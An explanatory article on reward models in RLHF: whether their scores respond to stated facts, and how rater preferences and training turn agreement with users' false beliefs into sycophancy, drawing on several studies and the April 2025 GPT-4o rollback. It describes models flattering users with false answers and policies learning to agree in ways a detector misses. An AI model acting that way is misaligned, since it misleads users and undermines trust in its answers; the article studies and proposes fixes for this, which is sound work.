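# Whether reward models track known facts when preference data and stated knowledge conflict

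## Reward models, and what it means for one to track a fact

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number scoring how good the answer is. AI developers use these scores to train assistants such as ChatGPT. The assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model is trained on people's choices between answers, which is why the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

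Developers rely on comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can look at two answers and pick one. Labellers may pick a false answer, though, because they don't know which one is true or care more about something else, and the facts can change after they choose. So for any given reward model, it is an open question whether the score responds to what is true.

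### How comparisons become a score

Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard recipe. Developers collect records that each hold a prompt, the answer a labeller chose and the answer the labeller rejected. They assume that the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

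$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Its input here is the score margin, which is one answer's score minus its rival's. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a margin of 2 gives 0.88. Training minimises $-\log\sigma(\text{margin of chosen over rejected})$, averaged over the records. This loss is about 0.13 for a pair where the chosen answer leads by 2 points and 2.13 where it trails by 2, so the pairs that the model still ranks wrongly influence training most.

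This formula depends only on the differences between scores. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A score of 4.0 therefore means little without another score to compare it with. The margin between two scores corresponds to how often people prefer one answer to the other. If 77 of every 100 comparisons favour answer A over answer B, the loss is lowest when A leads by $\ln(0.77/0.23)$, or about 1.2 points. That margin would be the same whatever people's reasons for preferring A.

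The model being trained against the score is the policy. In each round the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the better-scoring ones more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from a frozen copy of the original. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the exact solution for the idealised case:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}.$$

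Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the policy before this training, and β sets how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Training therefore multiplies the odds of one answer against another by $e^{\beta \times \text{margin}}$. If β is large, even a modest margin can make the policy almost certain to choose the higher-scoring answer over the other. Developers can also use the scores without changing the policy, by sampling N answers and keeping the highest-scoring one. This method, called best-of-N, uses only the order of the scores, so the size of the margin doesn't matter.

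Like a reward model, an LLM judge grades answers, but it is a general-purpose language model following written instructions. Lambert reproduces an influential early prompt in which accuracy is one of six criteria, alongside helpfulness, relevance, depth, creativity and level of detail. The judge considers these and then names a winner or declares a tie. Because the standard is in the instructions, a developer can change it by editing a paragraph, or can add a reference answer for the judge to grade against. Changing the standard of a conventional reward model usually requires new comparisons and new training.

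Both are graders, a term that also covers answer keys and automatic checks such as software tests. Shapira and colleagues point out that an automatic check of correctness is badly specified if it rewards wrong answers, whereas a reward learned from preferences may do so and still accurately summarize what the raters liked.

### Where a fact can be known

When labellers know a fact, it affects the score only through their choices, which convey little of what they know. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often not correct but merely better than the alternative, perhaps clearer or less wrong. A labeller who knows that both answers are false still has to pick one, and the recorded choice looks the same as any other.

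A fact can also be in the reward model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training. Developers usually build a reward model by taking a language model that has already learned from a huge body of text and adding a small layer that converts its final internal state into a score. The reward model inherits what the language model learned earlier. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. When they scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest. These are values rather than facts, but reward models presumably inherit facts in the same way.

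A small demonstration in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) comes closer to showing a reward model tracking a fact. It shows how the score changes over the course of an answer to "What is the capital of Italy?" With the answer "It is Rome", the score dips over the first two words and jumps when "Rome" appears. Continuing with "also known as The City of Love" lowers it. So the score reflects the fact even though the prompt doesn't state it. The score also reflects style, since "Rome" alone ends with a higher score than "It is Rome", which is equally true.

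Whether a model knows a fact depends partly on the definition of knowledge. *Inside-Out* (2025) treats a fact as a triple, such as (France, capital, Paris), and defines a model's knowledge of it relative to a scoring method, which assigns a number to each candidate answer. A reward model is one such method. By this definition, the same network could know a fact when it answers as a language model but seem not to know it when its reward layer scores the answers.

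Benchmarks usually test the knowledge stored in a reward model's weights. The factuality part of *RewardBench 2* (2025) tests whether a reward model can pick the accurate answer out of four. The answers include ordinary ones and ones from models told to insert subtle errors. Two language models checked the accuracy labels, and about 30% of the items were dropped because the two disagreed. Naturally occurring errors were harder to spot than planted ones. High accuracy on such a test is evidence of stored knowledge, but it doesn't show how the model would treat a fact it first encounters in its input.

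Apart from its weights, a grader can get a fact only from its input, which may include a reference answer, a document, a definition, or a remark from the user. The input matters most when the weights are out of date. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey, gives the example of a judge comparing two answers about COVID-19. If the judge's training predates the latest guidelines, it may mark the outdated answer as more accurate. The obvious remedy is to put the new guidelines in the prompt, provided the grader uses them.

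### The with-and-without test

Whether a grader makes use of a stated fact is something an experimenter can measure. Take two rival answers, one right and one wrong in light of the fact. Score both with the fact absent from the prompt, then score both again with the fact stated, and compare the margins. The grader tracks the fact if the margin moves towards the right answer. In symbols, with $f$ for the stated fact and $m$ for the margin of the right answer over the wrong one, the quantity of interest is

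$$\Delta = m(x + f) - m(x).$$

In an invented example, a government agency has just replaced its head, and a user asks who runs it. One answer names the new head and the other names the old one. The reward model's training data predate the change, and it scores the answer naming the old head 1.2 points higher. The experimenter then adds a sentence to the prompt announcing the appointment. The last column of the table applies the idealised formula above, with β = 3, to a policy that initially gave the two answers equally often.

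| Case | Margin of the new head's answer | Probability of preferring it | Its share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change not stated | −1.2 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Change stated, model tracks it | +0.3 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Change stated, model does not track it | −1.1 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

The reward model in the bottom row is insensitive, meaning its margin is about the same whether or not the prompt contains the fact. A policy trained with it learns to give the old name even when the prompt contains the announcement.

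The margin can rise and still leave the old name ranked first. If the margin had risen from −1.2 to −0.1, the model would have responded quite strongly to the change, but best-of-N would still have returned the old name whenever it had only these two answers to choose from. Both the change in the margin and its final value are therefore worth reporting.

Some of the movement in a model's scores may be noise. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on 26 reward models. It scored the same pairs of answers before and after a change that should not matter, and compared $\sigma(\text{margin})$ across many pairs instead of only counting how often the winner flipped. On chat prompts, adding a meaningless web link after the user's instruction significantly lowered the confidence of 13 of the 26 models in the better answer. A shift of 0.1 after a real announcement is therefore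 weak evidence that the model tracks the fact. A fair test needs a control sentence of the same length that has no bearing on the question. The control should probably also mention the new head in an irrelevant role, in case the model favours answers that repeat a name from the prompt.

### Not read, disbelieved or outweighed

If the margin moves no more than it does with the control sentence, at least three different faults could be the cause, and they need different fixes.

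A reward model may score answers without using the fact stated in the prompt, and the training loss permits this. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* that different records mostly contain different pairs of answers, so a reward model can lower the loss by learning which answers look good and ignoring the prompts. They tested this by replacing each prompt with random others from the same dataset. In a well-regarded public reward model, the margins stayed centred near their original values. If a margin barely changes when the whole prompt is replaced, adding one sentence to the prompt is unlikely to change it much.

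The grader may also read the fact but have its weights override it, which is what "disbelieved" means here. To distinguish this from not reading the fact, an experimenter can remove the conflict by inventing an agency that no training text mentions, stating who heads it, and running the test again. If the grader reads its prompt, its scores should now change, because nothing in the weights contradicts the statement. If they change for the invented agency but not for the real one, prior belief is the likely cause.

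Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, did something similar with thirteen LLM judges, which graded less accurately when the reference answer contradicted what they had learned. The researchers first asked the judge each question and, where its answer differed from the dataset's reference, used that answer as the new reference. Swapping references then caused almost no loss of accuracy, which suggests that the judges could follow the grading procedure and that the conflict had lowered their accuracy. The comparison uses only questions on which the judge disagreed with the dataset, though, so the judge's prior belief may often have been weak.

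The last possibility is that the fact does raise the correct answer's score, but other features raise the wrong answer's score more. The answer naming the old head might be longer or warmer, or might agree with what the user already thinks. Such features do affect reward models. In the audit by Zang and colleagues, replacing key words in the answers with synonyms significantly lowered the confidence of 20 of the 26 models on chat prompts. One test is to make the two answers identical except for the name. If the answer naming the new head now wins once the prompt states the change, the other differences between the answers caused the earlier result.

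Matching the answers will not always show whether the model registers a fact. If the fact is merely outweighed, the margin should move at least a little, but it can stay almost still when the layer that produces the score gives almost no weight to the part of the internal state that represents the fact. The experimenter then has to examine the internal state, or ask the underlying language model directly which answer is correct, and check whether that evidence changes while the score does not.

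*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) documents a gap of this kind in a language model that had to say whether a conclusion follows from its premises. The model answered YES every time, so its answers were right exactly half the time and gave no sign that it could tell valid conclusions from invalid ones. But the difference between its internal scores for YES and NO separated the two well, and moving the decision threshold raised accuracy to 81%. This shows that such a gap can exist, but the task was logic and the model was not a reward model, so the result is little evidence of how common the gap is among graders.

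These causes can occur together. A grader might miss parts of long prompts and also have a strong prior about the agency, and no single test will show exactly how much each contributes.

### Tracking the truth and following a reference

The agency example assumed that the announcement was true. If it is a forgery and the old head is still in office, it misleads the grader that moves its margin to +0.3, and the one that stays at −1.1 gives the better score, though neither grader has changed. When run only on true statements, the with-and-without test measures whether a grader follows what it reads, which is the same as tracking the truth as long as the text is correct.

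Whether a judge should rely on the reference it receives depends on its job. Lee and colleagues hold that an ideal judge in their setting does so even when the reference is false, because the protocol defines a correct answer as one that agrees with the reference. A judge whose task is to catch errors needs to detect when its materials are wrong or incomplete, and relying on them can make it worse at that task. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, found that four LLM judges caught fewer citations of replaced documents when given the documents' texts and a record with missing entries than when given the texts alone.

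To tell the two behaviours apart, an experimenter has to state falsehoods as well as truths. Even then, a true announcement of a recent change and a forged one look alike to a grader trained before both, because each contradicts what it learned. Unless the prompt offers further evidence, such as a date or a trustworthy source, a grader that accepts the true announcement will also accept the forgery.

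## How preferences for agreement become a reward for false answers

A user might ask whether muscle turns into fat when someone stops exercising, and add that they think it does. It doesn't, but an assistant may still reply that the user is basically right. Researchers use the term sycophancy for endorsing what a user believes even when it is false.

A reward model has reward tilt on such a prompt if answers that endorse the false belief score higher on average than answers that correct it. This can happen even when the reward model has learned the relevant fact, because a preference for agreement can outweigh it. Shapira and colleagues show mathematically how raters' choices can produce tilt and how much training then adds to it.

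### Which comparisons create tilt

An assistant's answer to the muscle question might agree with the user or correct the user. When raters compare two agreeing answers, their choice may show which one is clearer, but not whether agreement should outscore correction. Only a comparison between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can show that.

For each mixed pair, let $p$ be the probability that a rater picks the agreeing answer. The log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, is the score margin that the Bradley-Terry formula needs in order to reproduce $p$. Shapira and colleagues average it over all mixed pairs for a prompt:

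$$B(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{mixed pairs}}\left[\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right].$$

If the formula fits the raters' choices exactly, $B(x)$ equals the average score of the agreeing answers minus that of the correcting ones. The reward therefore favours agreement when $B(x)$ is positive and correction when it is negative.

Winning most of the comparisons isn't enough to make $B(x)$ positive. Imagine ten agreeing answers, each compared with the same correction. Raters pick nine of them 55% of the time. The tenth is so badly argued that they pick it only 2% of the time. A 55% win rate has log-odds of 0.20 and a 2% win rate has log-odds of −3.89, so the average is

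$$\frac{9\times 0.20-3.89}{10}\approx-0.21.$$

The agreeing answer is more likely to be preferred in nine pairs out of ten, yet the correcting answer gets a higher reward on average. Log-odds have no lower limit, so one pair in which the agreeing answer is very unlikely to be preferred can outweigh many in which it is slightly favoured. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen at any average win rate for agreeing answers below 100%.

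Real choices never fit the formula exactly, and then the sign of $B(x)$ can mislead. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which $B(x)$ is 0.32 but the best-fitting reward scores agreement 0.07 lower than correction. They also prove a limit on how far this can go. If all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the fitted probabilities for mixed pairs are off by ε on average, then the gap in average score is at least

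$$B(x)-\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}.$$

If the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is 2 percentage points, the subtracted term is about 0.22. A $B(x)$ of 0.85 would then be large enough to guarantee tilt, but 0.1 would not.

Raters might favour agreement with a false belief for at least two reasons. They may find the agreeing answer kinder or more supportive, even if they know it is false. Or they may share the user's mistake and choose the answer they think is true. The second reason should matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but didn't test, that collecting data this way produces more sycophantic reward models than using independent raters.

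### What training does with the tilt

Let $g$ be 1 for an answer that agrees with the false belief and 0 for one that corrects it, so that the average of $g$ is the share of answers that agree. For the idealised trained policy π, Shapira and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g]=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big(g,\,e^{\beta r}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[e^{\beta r}\big]}.$$

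The left-hand side is the change in the rate of agreement. On the right, $e^{\beta r}$ is the weight that training gives to an answer with score $r$. The covariance, taken over the answers that the policy gave before this training, measures whether agreeing answers tend to get larger weights than correcting ones. If $q$ is the share of those answers that agreed, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers, the covariance is $q(1-q)(m_1-m_0)$.

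Suppose that raters prefer agreement in 70% of mixed pairs, which gives a margin of 0.85, and that 20% of the policy's answers agree before training. Only differences in score matter, so let every correction score 0 and every agreeing answer 0.85. At a tilt strength β of 1, a correction has a weight of 1 and an agreeing answer has a weight of 2.33. The covariance between weight and agreement is 0.2 × 0.8 × 1.33, or 0.213, and the average weight is 1.27. Dividing the covariance by the average weight gives a rise of 17 percentage points, so the policy agrees 37% of the time after training. At a strength of 3, an agreeing answer has a weight of 12.7, and the policy endorses the false belief 76% of the time, more often than the raters preferred agreement.

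Because of the factor $q(1-q)$, training initially has little effect on a policy that almost never agrees. A policy that starts at 1% agreement only reaches about 2% at a strength of 1. This gives some protection to a policy that has already learned the fact and states it whatever the user thinks. The protection weakens as training gets stronger, and at a strength of 3 the same policy reaches 11%.

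Best-of-N has a similar theorem. Let $U(y)$ be the fraction of the policy's answers that score no higher than $y$. If ties are negligible, choosing the best of $N$ answers changes the rate of agreement by

$$N\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big(g,\,U^{N-1}\big).$$

Here, an answer's rank is used instead of its score. In the extreme case where every agreeing answer outscores every correction, the agreeing answers fill the top fifth of the ranking. The best of 4 answers then agrees 59% of the time, the chance that at least one of the four agrees, and the best of 16 agrees 97% of the time. In practice the two groups' scores overlap, so the agreement rate would rise more slowly as more answers are sampled.

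The average gap in score determines whether agreement rises or falls only when training is weak. In the earlier example, the ten agreeing answers had an average of −0.21. If 20% of the policy's answers agree at first, training at a strength of 0.2 lowers agreement slightly, as expected from the average. But at a strength of 3, agreement rises to 29%, because training nearly eliminates the one very low-scoring answer and the other nine all score a little above the correction. Shapira and colleagues give an opposite example, in which agreeing answers score higher on average but a few corrections with very high scores dominate as β grows.

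These theorems assume unlimited comparison data, a reward model that can give any score to any answer, and training that reaches the exact optimum. Real reward models learn from limited data and use the same weights for every prompt. What they learn from one kind of question can therefore affect their scores on another, which the theorems' assumptions rule out.

### How often public reward models are tilted

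To find out whether tilt is common, Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. The prompts were mostly factual questions with some pressure from the user. In one version, the user hesitantly suggests an answer, as in the muscle example. In another, the assistant has already answered and the user asks whether it is sure.

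For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under an instruction to support the user's position and 64 under an instruction to be accurate and correct any mistake. The researchers scored all 128 answers, and the agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The rate was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. It was similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones had no clear advantage.

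This also means the scores favoured correction on most prompts. The result is evidence of a frequent fault, not a general preference for agreement, and a count of prompts doesn't show how strongly the scores favoured one answer over the other on each prompt.

Some of the measured tilt may reflect the answers' tone or length rather than agreement. The two instructions probably produced answers that differed in tone as well as content, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have scored an encouraging style more highly. They didn't control for length or for how positive the answers sounded. Also, not every prompt contained a false belief. One of their examples asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue.

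To test whether tilt predicts behaviour, the researchers then divided the prompts by the sign of the average gap and ran best-of-N on answers from a different language model, which had not been instructed to agree or to correct. As N grew, the selected answers agreed more often on the prompts with tilt towards agreement and less often on the others. This is a fairly easy test to pass, because the same reward model both measured the tilt and selected the answers. It does show that tilt measured on deliberately agreeable answers carries over to answers written without such instructions. The language model also became more sycophantic after reinforcement learning, although this is only one comparison between a pair of models.

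### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

If the problem is that agreeing answers score too high, one fix is to lower their scores. Shapira and colleagues looked for the policy that stays as close as possible to the normally trained one without agreeing with false beliefs more often than before training. They measured closeness by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The solution is to train on a corrected reward whenever the user's belief is false:

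$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda(x)\,A(x,y),\qquad \lambda(x)=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

$A$ is 1 if the answer agrees and 0 otherwise. In the example with a margin of 0.85, the penalty is also 0.85, which removes the advantage of agreeing, so the policy keeps agreeing 20% of the time regardless of training strength. Every agreeing answer loses the same amount, so training can still favour the clearer of two agreeing answers or the clearer of two corrections. If the reward already favours correction strongly enough, the penalty is zero.

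The penalty holds sycophancy at its starting level but doesn't reduce it. If the policy endorsed the false belief in a fifth of its answers before training, it still endorses it that often afterwards.

To apply the correction, a developer needs a detector that recognises agreement. Agreement is easy to detect when an answer begins with "you're right" and much harder when the answer agrees by leaving something out or accepting the user's framing. Training against an imperfect detector also rewards agreement that the detector misses, so the policy may learn to agree in those ways.

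The developer also has to know which of the users' beliefs are false. Otherwise, the penalty would also apply when users are right and would push the policy towards contradicting them. The method therefore adjusts the score using facts from elsewhere, rather than getting the reward model to use facts it already holds, and works only for questions that someone, or some other system, can check.

Shapira and colleagues didn't train a policy with their penalty. The nearest test is in an earlier paper, Papadatos and Freedman's *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024). They trained a probe, a small classifier applied to the reward model's internal state, to recognise sycophantic answers, and subtracted its output from the reward. They then asked a language model for feedback on 300 poems, telling it that the user liked or disliked each one, and selected the highest-scoring of up to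 32 responses. As the number of responses grew, the user's opinion had more influence on the selected feedback under the ordinary reward and less under the corrected one.

That experiment shows that a reward model's internal state contains a usable signal of sycophancy, and that its normal score doesn't penalise sycophancy enough. But Papadatos and Freedman used only best-of-N, which leaves the policy unchanged, so the policy couldn't learn to evade the probe. The experiment also doesn't show whether the penalty would help with false beliefs, because feedback on a poem is largely a matter of taste.

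### Do human raters prefer agreement?

All of this depends on what raters choose. The best-known evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic that analysed 15,000 comparisons from the company's public HH-RLHF dataset. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. A statistical model then predicted the raters' choices from those features. It was right about 71% of the time on comparisons it hadn't seen, roughly as often as a large reward model trained on the same data.

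With other features held equal, matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of an answer being chosen, although no single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, so a reward model trained on this data would have to trade truth against agreement when a user was wrong.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. In each prompt, a user states a misconception and asks for a comment. The reward model scored a sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

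Much of the gap behind the 95% figure may come from comparing terse answers with polished ones. The bare corrections were short and gave no details, while each sycophantic answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts according to another reward model. The 45% figure is better evidence of a bias toward agreement because both answers argued for their position. But it covers only the misconceptions that Claude 2 itself rated most likely to be true, so the reward model may have lacked the relevant facts.

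A further experiment suggests that lack of knowledge wasn't the whole problem. The researchers put a short exchange before the conversation, in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant acknowledges the request. With this exchange added, the same reward model selected less sycophantic answers than it did without it. The reward model's weights hadn't changed, so it must have had some ability to distinguish truthful answers that its ordinary scores didn't fully reflect.

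Sharma and colleagues also showed crowdworkers the sycophantic answers alongside the explained corrections. Five people without internet access judged each pair. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These raters hadn't stated the false belief themselves, so they had no reason to defend it. Collecting more comparisons from similar raters would not remove the errors on questions where a well-written falsehood convinces most of them.

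Choosing the best of up to 32 ordinary answers with the Claude 2 reward model reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy measured, including changing an answer to suit the user's suggestion. During reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 became more likely to give biased feedback on users' arguments and to repeat users' mistakes. Some sycophancy was already present when that training began, so the reward model can't have been its only source.

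### Agreement with users who are right

Raters who choose an answer that agrees with the user may be flattering the user or may think the user is right. Telling these apart requires judging the user's claim. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Preference Data to Personalization* for three datasets of human preferences. In the first, HH-RLHF, crowdworkers choose the more helpful answer as if they had made the request. The second, Chatbot Arena, comes from a website where people vote on answers from competing models. The third, Community Alignment, collects choices from people in five countries to study differences in values.

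A language model rated how much each answer agreed with the user, on a seven-point scale from a strong challenge to explicit endorsement. It also judged whether the user's claim was valid. An answer counted as inappropriate agreement if it failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. The first three columns of numbers show how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one. The last column shows the same difference for inappropriate agreement. All figures are in percentage points.

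| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 | +2.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 | +2.0 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 | +0.1 |

Raters tended to prefer answers that agreed with the user, but much of this preference came from cases where the user had a valid point. Preferred answers were barely more likely than rejected ones to agree inappropriately. They were also less likely to strongly challenge a valid claim, which is a reason to prefer them unrelated to flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these datasets don't support the claim that people generally teach models to flatter them.

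A developer who looked only at a dataset's average would miss two exceptions that are large enough to matter. Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral or interpersonal claims. Even in Community Alignment, where the overall gap is tiny, American annotators favoured agreement with invalid factual claims by 10 points, though on only 375 pairs.

The measurements also depend on a language model as grader. Its grades matched those of human experts on 93% of 99 held-out examples, but the three language models tested as graders agreed with one another only moderately about which answers in the preference data were inappropriate. All three rated preferred answers as more agreeable in every dataset, so the direction of the overall result seems solid, but the small gaps for inappropriate agreement are less certain.

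This is compatible with the tilt that Shapira and colleagues found on 30–40% of their prompts. They chose prompts in which a user was usually wrong and then measured reward models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured raters' choices in ordinary data and didn't train models on them. A dataset could have almost no overall preference for false agreement and still produce a reward model tilted toward it on many questions.

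A reward model could learn to favor false answers from cases in which agreement was appropriate. In these cases, raters choose the agreeing answer because they know the user is right, but the preference data contain only their choice. A reward model that hasn't learned the fact can still predict that choice by scoring agreement highly. When a later user is wrong, the model then gives a higher score to the false answer that agrees with them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility, which would mean that the tilt toward agreement can arise even if raters never prefer a false answer.

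### Sycophancy from data that penalise false agreement

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, looked for that habit in the data used to train OLMo 3, an openly released language model, but found something else. OLMo 3's developers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The change in the policy's own probabilities serves as the score.

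To measure sycophancy, the researchers counted how often the model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one after a user told it, in one of 11 ways, that it was wrong. On 1,000 factual questions that the model first answered correctly, the rate rose from 12% before DPO to 32% after.

Sycophancy more than doubled, but the training pairs showed no overall preference for agreement that would explain the increase. Roughly 6% of both chosen and rejected answers agreed with the user. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a premise, it was chosen 87.3% of the time if the premise was true and only 10.6% of the time if it was false, which is the pattern a developer would want.

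Blank and colleagues trace the rise to the models that wrote the answers. In about half the data, a large model wrote every chosen answer and a small one wrote every rejected answer. On the same test of pushback, the large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. Training on this half alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that training favoured the small model's answers, the rate fell to 0.6%. The policy apparently learned to resemble the large model in general, including in ways that weren't visible in the large model's answers in the data.

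This limits what the mixed-pair analysis can explain. The covariance theorem holds for any reward, and DPO's implicit reward may well be tilted on prompts where a user pushes back. But the tilt can't have come from raters' choices on such prompts, because only 11 of the dataset's roughly 260,000 pairs had a user correcting a fact. In a real network, what the policy learns from one set of prompts spreads to others. The finding is also limited because the pairs came from AI models rather than human raters, and the experiments trained only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

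In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to stop sycophancy from increasing in OLMo 3 by removing suspicious pairs from the preference data and by penalising individual answers. Neither method helped much. Much like training less, they reduced sycophancy only by also keeping the model from learning some of what it otherwise would have.

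The researchers succeeded with a different kind of penalty, based on a direction in the model's internal activations that separates sycophantic answers from others. During training, they added a penalty when the margin between chosen and rejected answers depended on that direction. The model could still represent sycophancy internally, but training could no longer use it to widen the margin. Sycophancy stayed near its level before DPO while the model kept most of its benchmark gains, and the method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. A detector applied to finished answers would have found little to penalise in these pairs. This result doesn't directly test the agreement penalty that Shapira and colleagues propose, because their penalty applies to new answers that the policy writes to users with false beliefs.

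According to *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), models treat a user's claim as evidence and give it too much weight. This explanation doesn't start with rewards for pleasing people. In the paper's experiments, models also changed their answers to match claims from other sources, and more so when the source seemed reliable. When the user and an outside source backed different wrong answers, the models chose the outside source's answer more often, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they only aimed to please the user. Deference to users and deference to other sources also rose and fell together across models and interventions, so training a model to resist mistaken users might also make it less responsive to a correct document.

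### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and began restoring the previous version on April 28 because the update was too sycophantic. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. It described the change in the reward in a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

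OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

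Adding a feedback signal could have this effect even if the main reward stays the same. Suppose the main reward scores an agreeing answer 0.5 points below a correction, while the feedback signal scores it 0.8 points above. If the total reward is a weighted average of the two, it favours correction until the feedback signal's weight reaches about 38%, and agreement after that. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published the real weights.

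Thumbs ratings also come from the people who wrote the prompts, and Shapira and colleagues expect this arrangement to produce the most tilt. A user who believes something false may well think a correction is wrong.

The episode fits the theory but is weak evidence for it. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data, and OpenAI didn't report results from removing each change separately. Much of the behaviour OpenAI described, such as validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions, wasn't about facts.

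OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem, and its launch checks included no evaluation for sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the other evaluations looked good and the users who tried the model seemed to like it. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to the reward.

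## How much of the score depends on the question and its facts

A false answer can score well even if every rater preferred the truth, because the reward model may have learned to judge answers mostly by their own features, regardless of the question. A fact stated in the prompt would then have little effect on the score.

### Why training permits a reward model to ignore the prompt

Mao and colleagues observed that most pairs of answers appear only once in the training data. A reward model could therefore rank almost every pair correctly without using the prompt, by using some combination of features, such as length and fluency, that separates the chosen answers from the rejected ones.

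Ignoring the question raises the training loss only when the same pair of answers appears under different questions with opposite preferences. Suppose "Rome" and "Paris" appeared together twice, once under a question about Italy's capital and once under a question about France's. A model that ignored the question would give the pair the same margin both times, so any lead for "Rome" would help on one record and hurt on the other. Its lowest total loss would come from a margin of 0, which gives a loss of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, on each record. A model that used the question could bring both losses close to zero. Ordinary preference data contain few such pairs, so training does little to make the model use the question.

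### Splitting the margin in two

To measure how far a real model takes this shortcut, Mao and colleagues write the score as a sum:

$$r(x,y)=r_1(x,y)+r_2(y).$$

They call $r_2$ the prompt-free reward, because it depends only on the answer. The rest, $r_1$, is the prompt-related reward. Score margins split in the same way. For a given pair of answers, let $m(x)$ be the margin under prompt $x$. The prompt-free margin is the number $c$ that satisfies

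$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(m(x)-c)\big]=\tfrac12.$$

Once $c$ is removed, the model has no preference between the two answers on average, and any remaining preference comes from the particular prompt. The average gives more weight to prompts that are more likely to have produced these two answers. Because the left-hand side falls steadily as $c$ rises, a binary search can find $c$ without training a second model.

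Suppose a reward model scores "Rome" 3 points above "Paris" when the question is about Italy, and 1 point below when it is about France. If the two questions are equally likely, $c$ is 1, since $\sigma(2)$ and $\sigma(-2)$ average to one half. The model ranks the answers correctly both times, but it has a 1-point bias towards "Rome", and the question shifts the margin 2 points towards the correct answer.

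Mao and colleagues show that comparing two answers by the difference in their average scores over many prompts can mislead. If answer A scores a million on one prompt in a thousand and 0 on the rest, while answer B scores 0 on that one prompt and 1 on the rest, A's average is 1,000 and B's is about 1, even though the model scores B higher on 99.9% of prompts.

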